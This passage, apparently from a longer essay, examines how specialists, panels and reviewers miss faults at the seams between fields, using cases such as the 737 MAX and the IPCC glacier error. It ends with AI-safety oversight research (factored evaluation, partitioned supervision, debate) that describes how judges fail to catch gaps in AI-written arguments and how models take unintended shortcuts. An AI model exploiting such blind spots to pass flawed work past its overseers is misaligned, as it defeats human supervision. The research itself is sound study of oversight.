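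Neither the paper's critics nor its authors seem to blame the way it combined climate science and economics. The figures for Uzbekistan were bad data, which someone who knew the economic data could have found without any climate science. Spatial correlation is a less clear case, since regions resemble each other partly because of the weather. But economists who work with regional data deal with it regularly, and one of them could have caught the problem alone. The retraction is therefore better evidence that arguments drawing on several fields contain ordinary mistakes, which reviewers can miss, than that the fields were badly combined.

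### A function assessed in pieces

The other faults each concern one fact or inference, but sometimes specialists can't tell whether their own part is acceptable until they know how the other parts behave. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known example.

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The software could push the nose down to prevent a stall. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. DW reports that investigators suspected the software had forced the noses down because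 a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

How reliable such a sensor has to be depends on what the software does with a wrong reading. An occasional failure may be tolerable if the software can only nudge the nose slightly, but the same sensor is dangerous if the software can push the nose hard and repeatedly. It also depends on whether pilots will recognise the problem and how quickly they can respond. Experts on the sensor, the software and pilots' reactions could each approve their own part on a reasonable assumption about the other two, and the aircraft could still be unsafe.

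After the second crash, the FAA commissioned an inquiry by technical experts from its own staff, NASA and the aviation authorities of other countries, who submitted their findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019). Nobody had been responsible for evaluating MCAS as a whole. Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that the team found the certification documents had not evaluated it as "a complete and integrated function".

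Boeing's description of the MCAS software to the FAA also lacked full details of when it would switch on and how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. The inquiry concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying the software. Polek (2019), in *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, attributes this to the agency's poor awareness of what MCAS did and its limited involvement in oversight.

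Some of the blame belongs to the flow of information between the company and its regulator, since specialists cannot combine facts they don't have. The inquiry also found that the FAA was short of staff and expertise and had followed outdated procedures. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much harm came from dividing the assessment into parts. Still, a regulator with ample staff could have made the same mistake if each document it received dealt with only one part of the system.

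Separately from the inquiry, the FAA responded to the two crashes by setting up a board of independent experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesigned software. The board's review covered the whole function.

### A claim in front of the wrong reviewers

A long report may have many reviewers from the right field who never see the claim they are qualified to check. In the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Working Group I covers the physical science and Working Group II covers the effects on people and nature. In 2007 Working Group II's report stated that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Glaciologists knew that such large glaciers could not melt so fast.

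The IPCC took the date from a document that had cited a news story in *New Scientist*, as MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) explains. Graham Cogley, a glaciologist who helped to expose the mistake, believed that somebody had misread a 1996 report that gave the year as 2350, according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*. A reviewer who checked only the IPCC's citation would have found the date in the cited document.

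The physical scientists in Working Group I had approved their own volume, and the specialists in effects in Working Group II had approved theirs, which contained an erroneous claim about ice. The glaciologist Georg Kaser blamed the lack of checking between the two groups. He thought a single glaciologist from Working Group I would have caught the error by reading the Working Group II report carefully. Cogley likewise recommended that people working on different parts of the assessment work together more closely.

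However, an inquiry by the InterAcademy Council, which represents national academies of science, found that at least three reviewers, including the government of India, had challenged the passage in the draft report, according to Scientific American. The report's next sentence also undercut the claim by saying that the glaciers' area would shrink. The council blamed the review process for failing to check the scientific literature and take account of experts' comments, according to Deccan Herald (2010). Raloff, in *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, reported that the IPCC itself admitted that the paragraph's writers had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

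Kaser thought the right reader had not seen the passage, while the council found that several readers had objected to it. The council's account probably deserves more weight because the council examined the passage's history. But both can be true, since an objection from a glaciologist who had written part of the companion volume might have been harder to set aside than one from an outside reviewer. Either way, sending a claim to the right reviewers does little good unless its writers have to answer them.

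The aluminium tubes fit the same pattern, and Washington's pipes partly fit it. In the first two cases somebody objected to the specific claim that later proved wrong, and in Washington a general warning was in print. The panel in the city with the water report could likewise find every fault between the five fields and still fail to prevent the bad decision, if the people who combine the results are free to ignore its findings.

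### Why these cases give no failure rate

People know about these cases because something went wrong, so the cases don't show how often a given kind of seam between fields fails. Suppose that inquiries have documented ten failures of one kind of seam. The inquiries would read the same whether twenty arguments had a seam of that kind, which would make it very risky, or ten thousand did, which would mean it rarely fails.

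For disinfectants, there is some evidence about the successes. According to the summary of EPA's 2004 workshop, many water systems had converted to chloramine without developing lead or copper problems. One was a utility near San Francisco that serves 1.3 million people. It switched in 1998 and saw no change in the metal its pipes released, but it had already replaced all its known lead service connections by 1995. The inference that failed in Washington therefore held in many other places, sometimes because the pipes were different, but this doesn't show that anybody at those utilities had checked it.

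The IPCC report is also somewhat reassuring. After the glacier mistake was found, critics searched all 938 pages for more, and Carbon Brief says that it remained the only substantial error. Few documents that cross so many fields have had such hostile readers. But those readers were mostly looking for false statements, and a bad inference from one true statement to another is harder to spot, particularly if the two are in different chapters.

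The collection also leans towards faults that people are likely to notice. Lead in tap water shows up in tests, an aircraft crash brings in investigators, and a famous trial or a startling forecast attracts critics. If the water report's estimate of illnesses prevented were a fifth too high, the city might never find out. Small faults like this, which no inquiry will ever examine, could well be the most common kind when one field uses another's results.

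Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will usually find a step that nobody examined. Successful projects probably contain many such steps too, which happened to be sound. Finding one in a failed argument is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure, unless someone can trace how it did so. In Washington, the return to chlorine and the analysis of the pipes provided fairly strong evidence of how the failure occurred. For the 737 MAX, it is harder to separate the effects of the fragmented assessment from those of the missing information and the shortage of staff.

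To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose the arguments before knowing how they turned out. For example, they could list every utility that switched to chloramine in a given decade and compare lead levels in tap water before and after the switch. This would give a failure rate for only one kind of connection between fields. They would learn almost nothing from it about whether a dose measured in laboratory animals applies to a city's residents.

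## Do panels of specialists find the faults between their fields?

Unlike specialists who sign off separately, the members of a panel can talk to one another. If the city's corrosion engineer and toxicologist discussed the metal in the old pipes, for example, the city would avoid a bad decision. Psychologists have studied for forty years how well groups combine facts that different members know, though mostly with students and simpler problems.

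### When each member holds part of the answer

In a *hidden profile*, the facts that everyone in a group knows favour a worse option, and the group can find the best one only by pooling facts that each member alone holds. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's full description had 16 items. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the remaining items were neutral.

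In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, which were divided so that the four members together had all eight. Each member also read all four of B's good points and only one of the bad ones, and so had reason to prefer B. In another version, two members had reason to prefer B and two had reason to prefer C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to bring out more facts.

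| | Everyone read everything | Facts favoured B | Facts split the group between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

Of the 38 groups whose facts were scattered, only seven (18%) chose A, so picking a name at random would have worked better. Discussion slightly reduced support for A, and disagreement between B's and C's supporters did not help. All seven successful groups began with at least two members who preferred A, so even these groups may not have discovered A's merits through discussion.

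Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they have read. A fact that all four have read then comes up 87% of the time, and a fact that only one has read, 40%. People also tend to argue for the option they already favour. Memory tests fitted this account. After the discussion, members of the groups with scattered facts remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read before they met, but hardly any more of the bad points their colleagues could have told them.

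The students knew that others might have read different things. But they had to hand back the descriptions before the discussion and rely on memory, so a panel that can consult its papers during the discussion might do better.

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the result. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information. Larger groups typically talked longer but spent a greater share of that time on what everyone already knew. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) and *Consilience* (2026) both report that groups of AI agents fail at these tasks in similar ways.

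The five members of the city's panel all know the thirty-page report, but each is the only one who knows much about their own field, such as chemistry or toxicology. If the panel behaves like the student groups, it will mainly discuss what the report says. The metal in the pipes isn't in the report, so it will come up only if the engineer happens to mention it. All five members will probably also arrive in favour of the report, since none has found anything wrong with their own part.

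The comparison works well for that defeater, because two members of the panel hold the two facts needed to see it. It works less well for the boundary between chemistry and toxicology, where the panel can't pool the missing fact because nobody has it. Discussion there can at most make the members notice that they don't know.

### What helps a group to pool its facts

More discussion doesn't help if it stays on facts that everyone already has. In an experiment reported in *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors was nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their time on facts that everyone had, but only the amount they discussed facts that some members lacked affected the quality of their decisions. The heart-rate study likewise found that neither the length of the discussion nor group size made a significant difference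 to how well groups did.

Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to help much either. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each characteristic of a candidate a numerical rating, so that participants could not reasonably disagree about which characteristics were good, and paid them for choosing the best candidate. The groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review, lists several other things that seem to help: disagreement within the group, asking people to recall what they know before the meeting, and making members aware of one another's expertise. Disagreement made no difference in Stasser and Titus's study, so its benefit may depend on what people disagree about. Members of the city's panel know one another's expertise from the start. But the "experts" in hidden-profile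 experiments are usually people who have been given extra facts that anyone can understand, whereas a corrosion engineer's remark about the solubility of a metal may mean very little to an epidemiologist.

The members' understanding of their task also matters. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, while others believed they could only make a judgement. The groups that thought they could solve it were more likely to name the culprit. If this carries over to panels, the city should tell its specialists that the report probably contains a fault and ask them to find it, rather than ask whether they approve.

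A panel can also appoint someone to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is better hidden.

Even pooling all the information may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion that included every fact. People who had started with a misleading set of facts still hardly ever found the best candidate. They apparently gave more weight to facts that agreed with their first impression. Later experiments suggested that this bias alone would cause almost half of all groups to fail, even if they exchanged everything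 and coordinated perfectly. So the city probably shouldn't ask each specialist for a verdict before the panel meets. It could instead ask them to list what they know about the subject that the report leaves out.

There is also some evidence that discussion helps. *Process gains in group decision making* compared real groups with their members' earlier judgements and with an estimate of what they could have achieved by working together perfectly. Discussion improved on the earlier judgements but fell well short of the estimate, mainly because members shared too little with each other. These data were preliminary, and Stasser and Titus's groups did no better after talking than before, but groups do sometimes work out what none of their members knew beforehand.

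### Deference on funding panels

Members of a real panel also have to judge claims from fields they have not studied. Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006), in *Beyond blind faith*, studied how they do this on 12 American panels awarding fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. The researchers could not attend the meetings, which were confidential, so they relied on 81 interviews with panellists, chairs and programme officers, usually held within a few weeks of the decision.

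The panellists had equal votes but by custom deferred to whoever knew the subject. One historian wanted to dispute some of a colleague's verdicts, but gave way when that colleague, a specialist on Russia, said that there were already eleven books in Russian on the topic. An anthropologist who did not feel competent to judge philosophy proposals always deferred on them. Another historian was almost uncomfortable with how readily the others accepted judgements on history, but accepted their judgements on their own fields just as readily. Doubting an expert's judgement broke this custom, and such breaches were the most frequent cause of conflict.

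Panellists also tried to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's own discipline, and they avoided criticising other disciplines' methods. This is a sensible way to share money fairly among anthropologists and political scientists. It is less useful for checking an argument that spans disciplines, because someone has to ask whether a result that meets one discipline's standards is good enough for its use in another. Five specialists who each respected the others' methods could all avoid asking that question out of courtesy.

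Most panellists believed they were hardest on proposals from their own field, partly because they could see the flaws. An English professor described giving high marks to exciting proposals from unfamiliar fields and then hearing from another panellist that the work was unoriginal. One chair said that the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals got through. *Applicants as reviewers*, a study of a scheme in which applicants review each other's proposals, provides some numerical support. Reviewers from outside a proposal's discipline gave very slightly higher scores.

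This leniency toward other fields is a problem where one field relies on another's results. A toxicologist who takes a figure from a chemist is an outsider to chemistry and will probably judge the figure leniently. The chemist would be stricter, but may never see how the toxicologist used it. An English scholar who had applied a well-known theory to some government records described a similar worry to Lamont and colleagues. Other people could judge whether the scholar had used the theory properly, but nobody else knew the records well enough to tell if the scholar had misread them.

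Every panellist interviewed thought that their panel had found the most deserving proposals. The study explains how panels come to see their decisions as fair, but does not measure whether they were right. Fellowship proposals are also plans for research, so they contain fewer inferences to check than finished reports. The interviews are therefore good evidence that specialists defer to one another, but only indirect evidence that they miss faults as a result.

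Some panels rely less on deference. In *Conclave in the Tower of Babel*, Laudel (2006) studied how reviewers assessed proposals from networks of research groups in different specialities. The procedure gave applicants a stronger position than usual and forced the reviewers to learn about each other's fields. Laudel thought it would work only where research across fields is common and the fields are not too far apart, which might include chemistry and toxicology but probably not corrosion and epidemiology.

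### Do mixed proposals fare worse?

If reviewers struggle with work that combines fields, such work might win funding less often. Bromham and colleagues (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. They scored each proposal by how evenly it drew on different fields and how far apart those fields were, using a measure biologists developed for species diversity. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to win funding, even after the researchers allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

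Nature Asia reports that Bromham and colleagues considered two explanations for the lower success rate of proposals that mixed fields. Reviewers may have been poorly equipped to evaluate every part of a mixed proposal, or the mixed proposals may have been worse on average. The second explanation could even count in the panels' favour, because if mixed proposals contain more faults and reviewers notice them, fewer would be funded. Funding rates can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how good the rejected proposals were.

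The council later recruited more assessors with interdisciplinary experience and let applicants label their own proposals as interdisciplinary. In 2017 it funded 18.5% of the proposals with that label and 18.7% of all proposals, according to the Australian Research Council's *Interdisciplinary projects*. These similar rates do not establish that the changes removed the gap. They cover all of the council's main grant schemes, and the label applies equally to a project joining two neighbouring specialities and one joining physics and law, whereas Bromham and colleagues had measured the distance between the fields.

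Researchers who work across fields often complain that reviewers lack the necessary expertise. This was the most common complaint about reviewing in *Not real or too soft?* (2025), a survey of people who do interdisciplinary research in software engineering, with 14 participants giving examples. Reviewers from different backgrounds also sometimes asked for conflicting revisions. Authors are not neutral judges of the people who criticise their work, but conflicting requests can be useful because they may be the only visible sign that the reviewers' fields require different things of the same result.

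Gabriele Bammer, who studies how to combine research from different disciplines, comes closest to describing the problem of checking the links between fields. In LSE's *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer suggests that reviewers from single disciplines may be poorly equipped to judge how the parts are combined. Bammer's letter to *Nature*, *Funding*, gives an example from a study of whether doctors could treat heroin users with pharmaceutical heroin. The researchers also had to ask whether a programme that seemed permissive would affect illicit drug use and attract users from elsewhere. A doctor could approve the treatment without considering this. Bammer proposes adding panel members who have done interdisciplinary research, because they are more likely to see why such a question matters.

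### Adding a reviewer from the missing field

Trials of peer review give firmer evidence on a narrower question. Medical papers nearly always depend on statistics, but medical journals often send them only to doctors. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly chose about half the papers to go to a statistical reviewer as well. In a separate random selection, they chose about half and suggested that the clinical reviewers of those papers use a checklist.

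Two evaluators scored each paper before and after review without knowing which reviewers it had. They rated 36 items from one to five, so scores could range from 36 to 180. The 115 papers that completed the process averaged 84.5 before review. Adding a statistical reviewer increased the improvement by 5.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 6.7). Suggesting a checklist increased it by 0.9 points, which could easily have been chance. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* later combined this trial with another on statistical reviewers and also found a benefit, but the same team had run both trials at the same journal.

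A gain of 5.5 points is modest, since raising a single item from the worst score to the best would add four points. But it is evidence that a specialist from a missing field improves a document that other experts have already reviewed.

Most of this improvement was in the statistics or in how clearly the authors presented their work. Ten of the 36 items on the scale improved significantly, led by the quantitative methods, clear reporting and the study's design. None of the ten concerned a paper's discussion, where the items cover whether the authors acknowledge the study's limitations, generalise properly and state their conclusions with suitable strength. Those items are the closest on the scale to the boundary between statistics and medicine, because they concern what a doctor may conclude from the numbers. The trial was small for detecting changes in single items, so the statisticians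 may still have improved the discussions, but the results suggest that new reviewers put most of their effort into the part they know best.

The exposure specialist whom the city could hire would play the statistical reviewer's role in the water report. On this evidence, the specialist would probably improve what the report says about exposure, and might or might not ask how the toxicologist used it.

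### How much does discussion recover?

Groups can work out things that none of their members knew, and the experiments have identified several ways to help them do it. A panel that meets therefore has an advantage over five specialists who sign separately. The advantage is probably greatest for defeaters like the metal in the pipes.

But in the same experiments, groups usually neglected what only one member knew, and on a panel of specialists nearly everything except the report is known to only one member. Deference makes this worse. The students in the hidden-profile experiments felt free to question each other, whereas a funding panellist who questioned a colleague's expertise risked a quarrel. A panel that meets for an afternoon, hears each specialist confirm their own part and then votes has probably done little more than approve the parts separately. It may also do some harm if the city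 believes that the five have checked the whole argument together.

None of these studies planted faults at the seams of an argument and counted how many a panel found. The hidden-profile experiments had a known right answer, but they didn't involve real fields. The studies of funding panels did, but there was no known right answer to check the panels' judgments against. The statistical-review trials measured quality, mostly within one field. These studies therefore provide no figure to replace the 90% that the earlier calculations assumed for a seam, either before or after a panel meets.

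A study of whether panels find these faults looks feasible. Editors at the *British Medical Journal* have planted errors in a medical paper and counted how many each reviewer reported. Researchers could do the same with a report that crosses several fields, planting some errors within one field's part of the argument and others where the parts connect. They could then compare the errors found by specialists who meet as a panel with those found by specialists who work alone.

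### Making somebody responsible for the seams

A panel can also make particular people responsible for the seams between fields instead of relying on chance remarks. The simplest way is to name one person for each seam. That person need not know, for example, whether the concentration at the treatment works is a fair measure of the dose, but has to get an answer from somebody and sign for it. If nobody could vouch for a seam, the city would find out before acting on the report.

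Engineers on large projects write down what each component must supply to the next, but the document is not enough unless somebody checks that both sides follow it. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor's software reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in imperial units, while the navigators' software treated the figures as metric. The specification for that data called for metric units.

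A list of seams also covers only the connections that the report makes, so it would miss the metal in the pipes. To look for such defeaters, the city could ask each of the ten pairs of specialists to talk for half an hour about how their subjects might affect one another. That would take five hours in total and give the engineer and the toxicologist a good chance of finding the defeater. But ten fields would make 45 pairs, and finding some defeaters takes three specialists.

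Another arrangement requires each specialist to restate the result they are borrowing, along with its limits, until the person who supplied it agrees. The chemist would then routinely learn how the toxicologist means to use the concentration figure, without having to ask a question that might seem rude. The chemist would also apply their strictness about chemistry to the toxicologist's restatement, instead of only to a fragment that was already sound. Laudel's account of reviewers who had to learn about each other's fields is encouraging, but it is not a test of restating. Someone could also restate a result perfectly and then misuse it later, so the supplier should also read the passages that use it.

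### LIGO's blind injection

All of these arrangements depend on people thinking of the right question. An end-to-end test can reveal a fault nobody has thought of, because it runs a case with a known answer through every step and compares the final result with that answer.

A well-known example in science comes from LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space caused by violent events such as the collision of two black holes. Each observatory sends laser light along two arms four kilometres long and looks for minute changes in their relative length. To claim a detection, hundreds of scientists have to combine work on lasers and mirrors, computing, statistics, and the theory that predicts the signal from such collisions, and hardly anyone could check all of it.

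In September 2010, before anyone had detected a gravitational wave, a small group secretly moved LIGO's mirrors in the pattern that two dense objects would produce as they spiralled together. The group also added a matching signal at Virgo, a partner observatory in Italy. The other scientists knew that such a *blind injection* might happen, but not when. Software flagged the signal within minutes, and the team alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. Since that was near the constellation Canis Major, they called the event the Big Dog.

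The scientists then spent about six months treating it as possibly real. They checked the instruments, estimated that noise would produce a signal that strong less than once in 7,000 years, argued about the wording and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 they met in California to learn whether the signal was real, and the people in charge of the injection revealed that it was fake.

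The test checked many of the handoffs between specialties at once. If the instrument specialists had given the analysts a wrongly calibrated measurement, or the analysts had misjudged how often noise imitates a signal, the result might not have matched what the group had put in. The test also checked whether people were willing to claim a detection. In 2007, the collaboration had noticed an earlier blind injection but judged the signal too weak to announce as a detection. When a real wave arrived in September 2015, one of the first questions members asked was whether it was another injection.

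But even this test was not fully end to end, because it could not check anything that came before the mirrors moved. The group took the shape of the fake signal from the same theory that the analysts used to look for it. If real collisions had produced quite different waves, the scientists could have found the Big Dog and still missed every real event.

Few fields can copy LIGO's test. Every gravitational wave reaches LIGO's scientists as a movement of the same few mirrors, so they could make a fake signal that looked real to everybody who analysed the data. They knew the right answer because they had invented the signal. All the specialists belonged to organisations that had agreed to the deception, and six months of work on a false discovery harmed nobody. The city has no single place to insert a fake signal that would reach all its specialists. It can't give its residents a known number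 of fake illnesses and see whether the chemist, the toxicologist and the epidemiologist all arrive at that number.

The city can test the panel by planting a fault in the report. An official could have somebody insert a bad step between two fields into the panel's copy, warn the members that there may be one, and remove it before anyone acts on the advice. If the panel missed the fault, the city would have good reason not to rely on its approval. Finding it would justify somewhat more trust, but the test only covers faults that somebody can think of, and the metal in the pipes is dangerous because nobody thought of it.

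## Can judges who each see one piece assess the whole argument?

The members of a panel can all read the whole report. Researchers in AI safety have studied a more extreme division of labour, in which each judge sees one small piece and nobody needs to understand the rest. They study it because they are working on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. If the method worked, the city could send every step of the water report, including the four seams, to a different person and combine the answers.

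### One step per judge

In *factored evaluation*, each judge assesses one step of an argument and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. Unlike piecewise approval, it covers every inference, including the step from several claims to the conclusion they support. The research organisation Ought published an early test in January 2020, in which people wrote all the arguments and made all the judgments.

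The arguments were about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert, Ought's term for someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that they could judge true or false with at least 90% confidence. The expert then built a *claim tree* to support the claim, whether or not it was true. In the largest trees, several subclaims supported the main claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations as evidence against each step.

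The judges never saw the review. One might see a subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim with its subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments.

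In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| What the judges assessed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim, from quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, from subclaims and quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

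With the largest trees, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. This result depended on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data, under which a step failed if even one judge rated it below about 23%. Under a more ordinary setting, in which a step passed if roughly three quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, precision fell to about 0.6. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought described the method as brittle.

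Under that second setting, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was absent. One of Ought's examples is the claim that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
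- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history, not of its politics. None of the four subclaims contradicts this, so the fault is in the inference from them to the main claim. The people who judged that inference saw all four subclaims and still missed the gap. The second expert could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as objections, and no quotation from a film review shows that an argument has left something out.

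The step between chemistry and toxicology in the water report can fail in the same way, even when both findings are right. Ought's result suggests that having a judge check this step is not enough if the judge expects a fault to look like a false statement. Ought thought that simpler steps and explanations from objectors would help, but had not tried either.

A judge can also reason well about one piece and still be wrong because of something in another. Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which makes the claim fairly likely. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, as other parts of the review made clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But these hints were scattered over perhaps 5,000 characters, and an objector had only about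 200. The metal in the city's pipes is a defeater of this kind, because someone who sees only the toxicology of by-products has no reason to think of it.

Dividing an argument can hide its strengths too. In one review, the critic praised a film mainly by describing its scenes, and no single sentence gave much indication of its quality. A judge would have to read more than one line to tell that the critic liked the film. The pieces of a convergent argument also often show little individually, which helps to explain why the method rejected so many true claims.

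More recent work on AI systems has found that a solution can be flawed even when every step is correct. Models sometimes solve a hard science problem by a shortcut, such as searching numerically for the answer when the problem was meant to test analysis. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), only about 42% of the solutions that a step-by-step checker flagged as shortcuts really were shortcuts. A report to the city could similarly contain no faulty step and still answer a slightly different question from the one the city asked.

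Ought hoped to move on to larger trees and collections of books. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on a forum. The researcher Wei Dai later found nothing newer and asked there whether these were the last results. The experiment is still useful because its arguments had known faults, but film reviews require no specialist knowledge. It tested whether people can judge an inference out of context, which is probably easier than judging an inference from one science to another.

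### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes a specialist sees the whole question but can recognise only one of the possible answers. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right when no single person could check its answers.

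The method requires questions with a fixed number of options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the option in that person's field is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organisers have the answer, and if the specialist says no, they have ruled out one option.

They can then calculate the system's accuracy, A, from the rate r at which it picks the option that the specialist ruled out. A correct answer is never the ruled-out option. When the system is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of these, so the two coincide once in K − 1 times. Therefore

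r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

With four options, a system that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time must be wrong 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 70%. The option must be drawn at random, because specialists who could choose which one to reject might pick the most absurd. The system would hardly ever choose that option, so the formula would overestimate its accuracy.

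A rejection provides less information than a correct answer. With K options and an accuracy of A, matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections, which is nearly four in this example. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions whose answers they already knew, using a program to generate the rejections. On abstracts of medical papers, sorted by type of disease, they estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8% from rejections and 70.4% from correct answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, and the one from rejections varied a great deal between runs. Yin and colleagues also used rejections as feedback for programs that design AI workflows automatically, and the resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The formula works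 given enough data, but no cardiologist or financial analyst took part, so the tests do not show how reliably real specialists can say "not mine".

The method scores a system's average performance over many questions but gives little information about any one answer. In the four-option example, an answer has a 70% chance of being right before its specialist judges it and a 78% chance if it passes. Nobody checks the reasoning either, so a system that names the right disease for a bad reason gets full marks.

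The method also assumes that the right answer lies within one specialist's field. Yin and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for a software bug could each say whether it comes from their own component. But if the bug arises from how two sound components work together, every engineer could truthfully answer "not ours", and they would rule out every option. The city's chemist and toxicologist could likewise each truthfully say that an error in the dose did not come from their field. At most, the method could give the city a track record for the AI system that wrote its report, on questions simpler than the report.

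### Letting one disputed step stand for the whole

Another approach lets AI systems choose which piece the judge sees. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, each trying to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater has a reason to pick the most damaging reply available, so the judge hears only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible arguments.

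A mathematical example shows why checking one line may be enough. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, which the judge has no time to count. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. As long as Bob can always tell which half is wrong, the judge will catch a false total, and if Alice's total is right, Bob has no error to point to.

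Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters had unlimited ability and played perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

Debate suits arguments that cross fields because the debaters can know more fields than the judge does. A debater trained on both corrosion and toxicology could bring up the metal in the city's pipes, even though it appears nowhere in the report. Ought's objectors could not do this because they could only quote.

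The judge's task is harder at a seam than in the example of the primes, where the judge can see that the two halves make up the whole. At a seam, the debaters disagree about whether the parts add up to the conclusion. Suppose Alice defends the claim that fewer residents will fall ill by saying that the new disinfectant leaves less by-product at the works and that smaller doses of by-product do less harm. Both statements are true, so if Bob may only pick one and call it false, he loses even if the two together don't support her conclusion.

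In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in trials with people as debaters and judges, and called it "misleading implications". Their solution adds a question to every round, which asks which answer is better *given* what the debaters have just said. Bob can choose to argue about that question, which lets him directly attack the step from those statements to the answer.

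Somebody still has to decide the disputed point. Bob might say that by-products can change on the way to people's homes, and Alice that they change very little. If there are measurements from household taps, either debater can produce them, and even a layperson can decide who is right. More debate won't help if nobody has taken any measurements. Irving and colleagues similarly note that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

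### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

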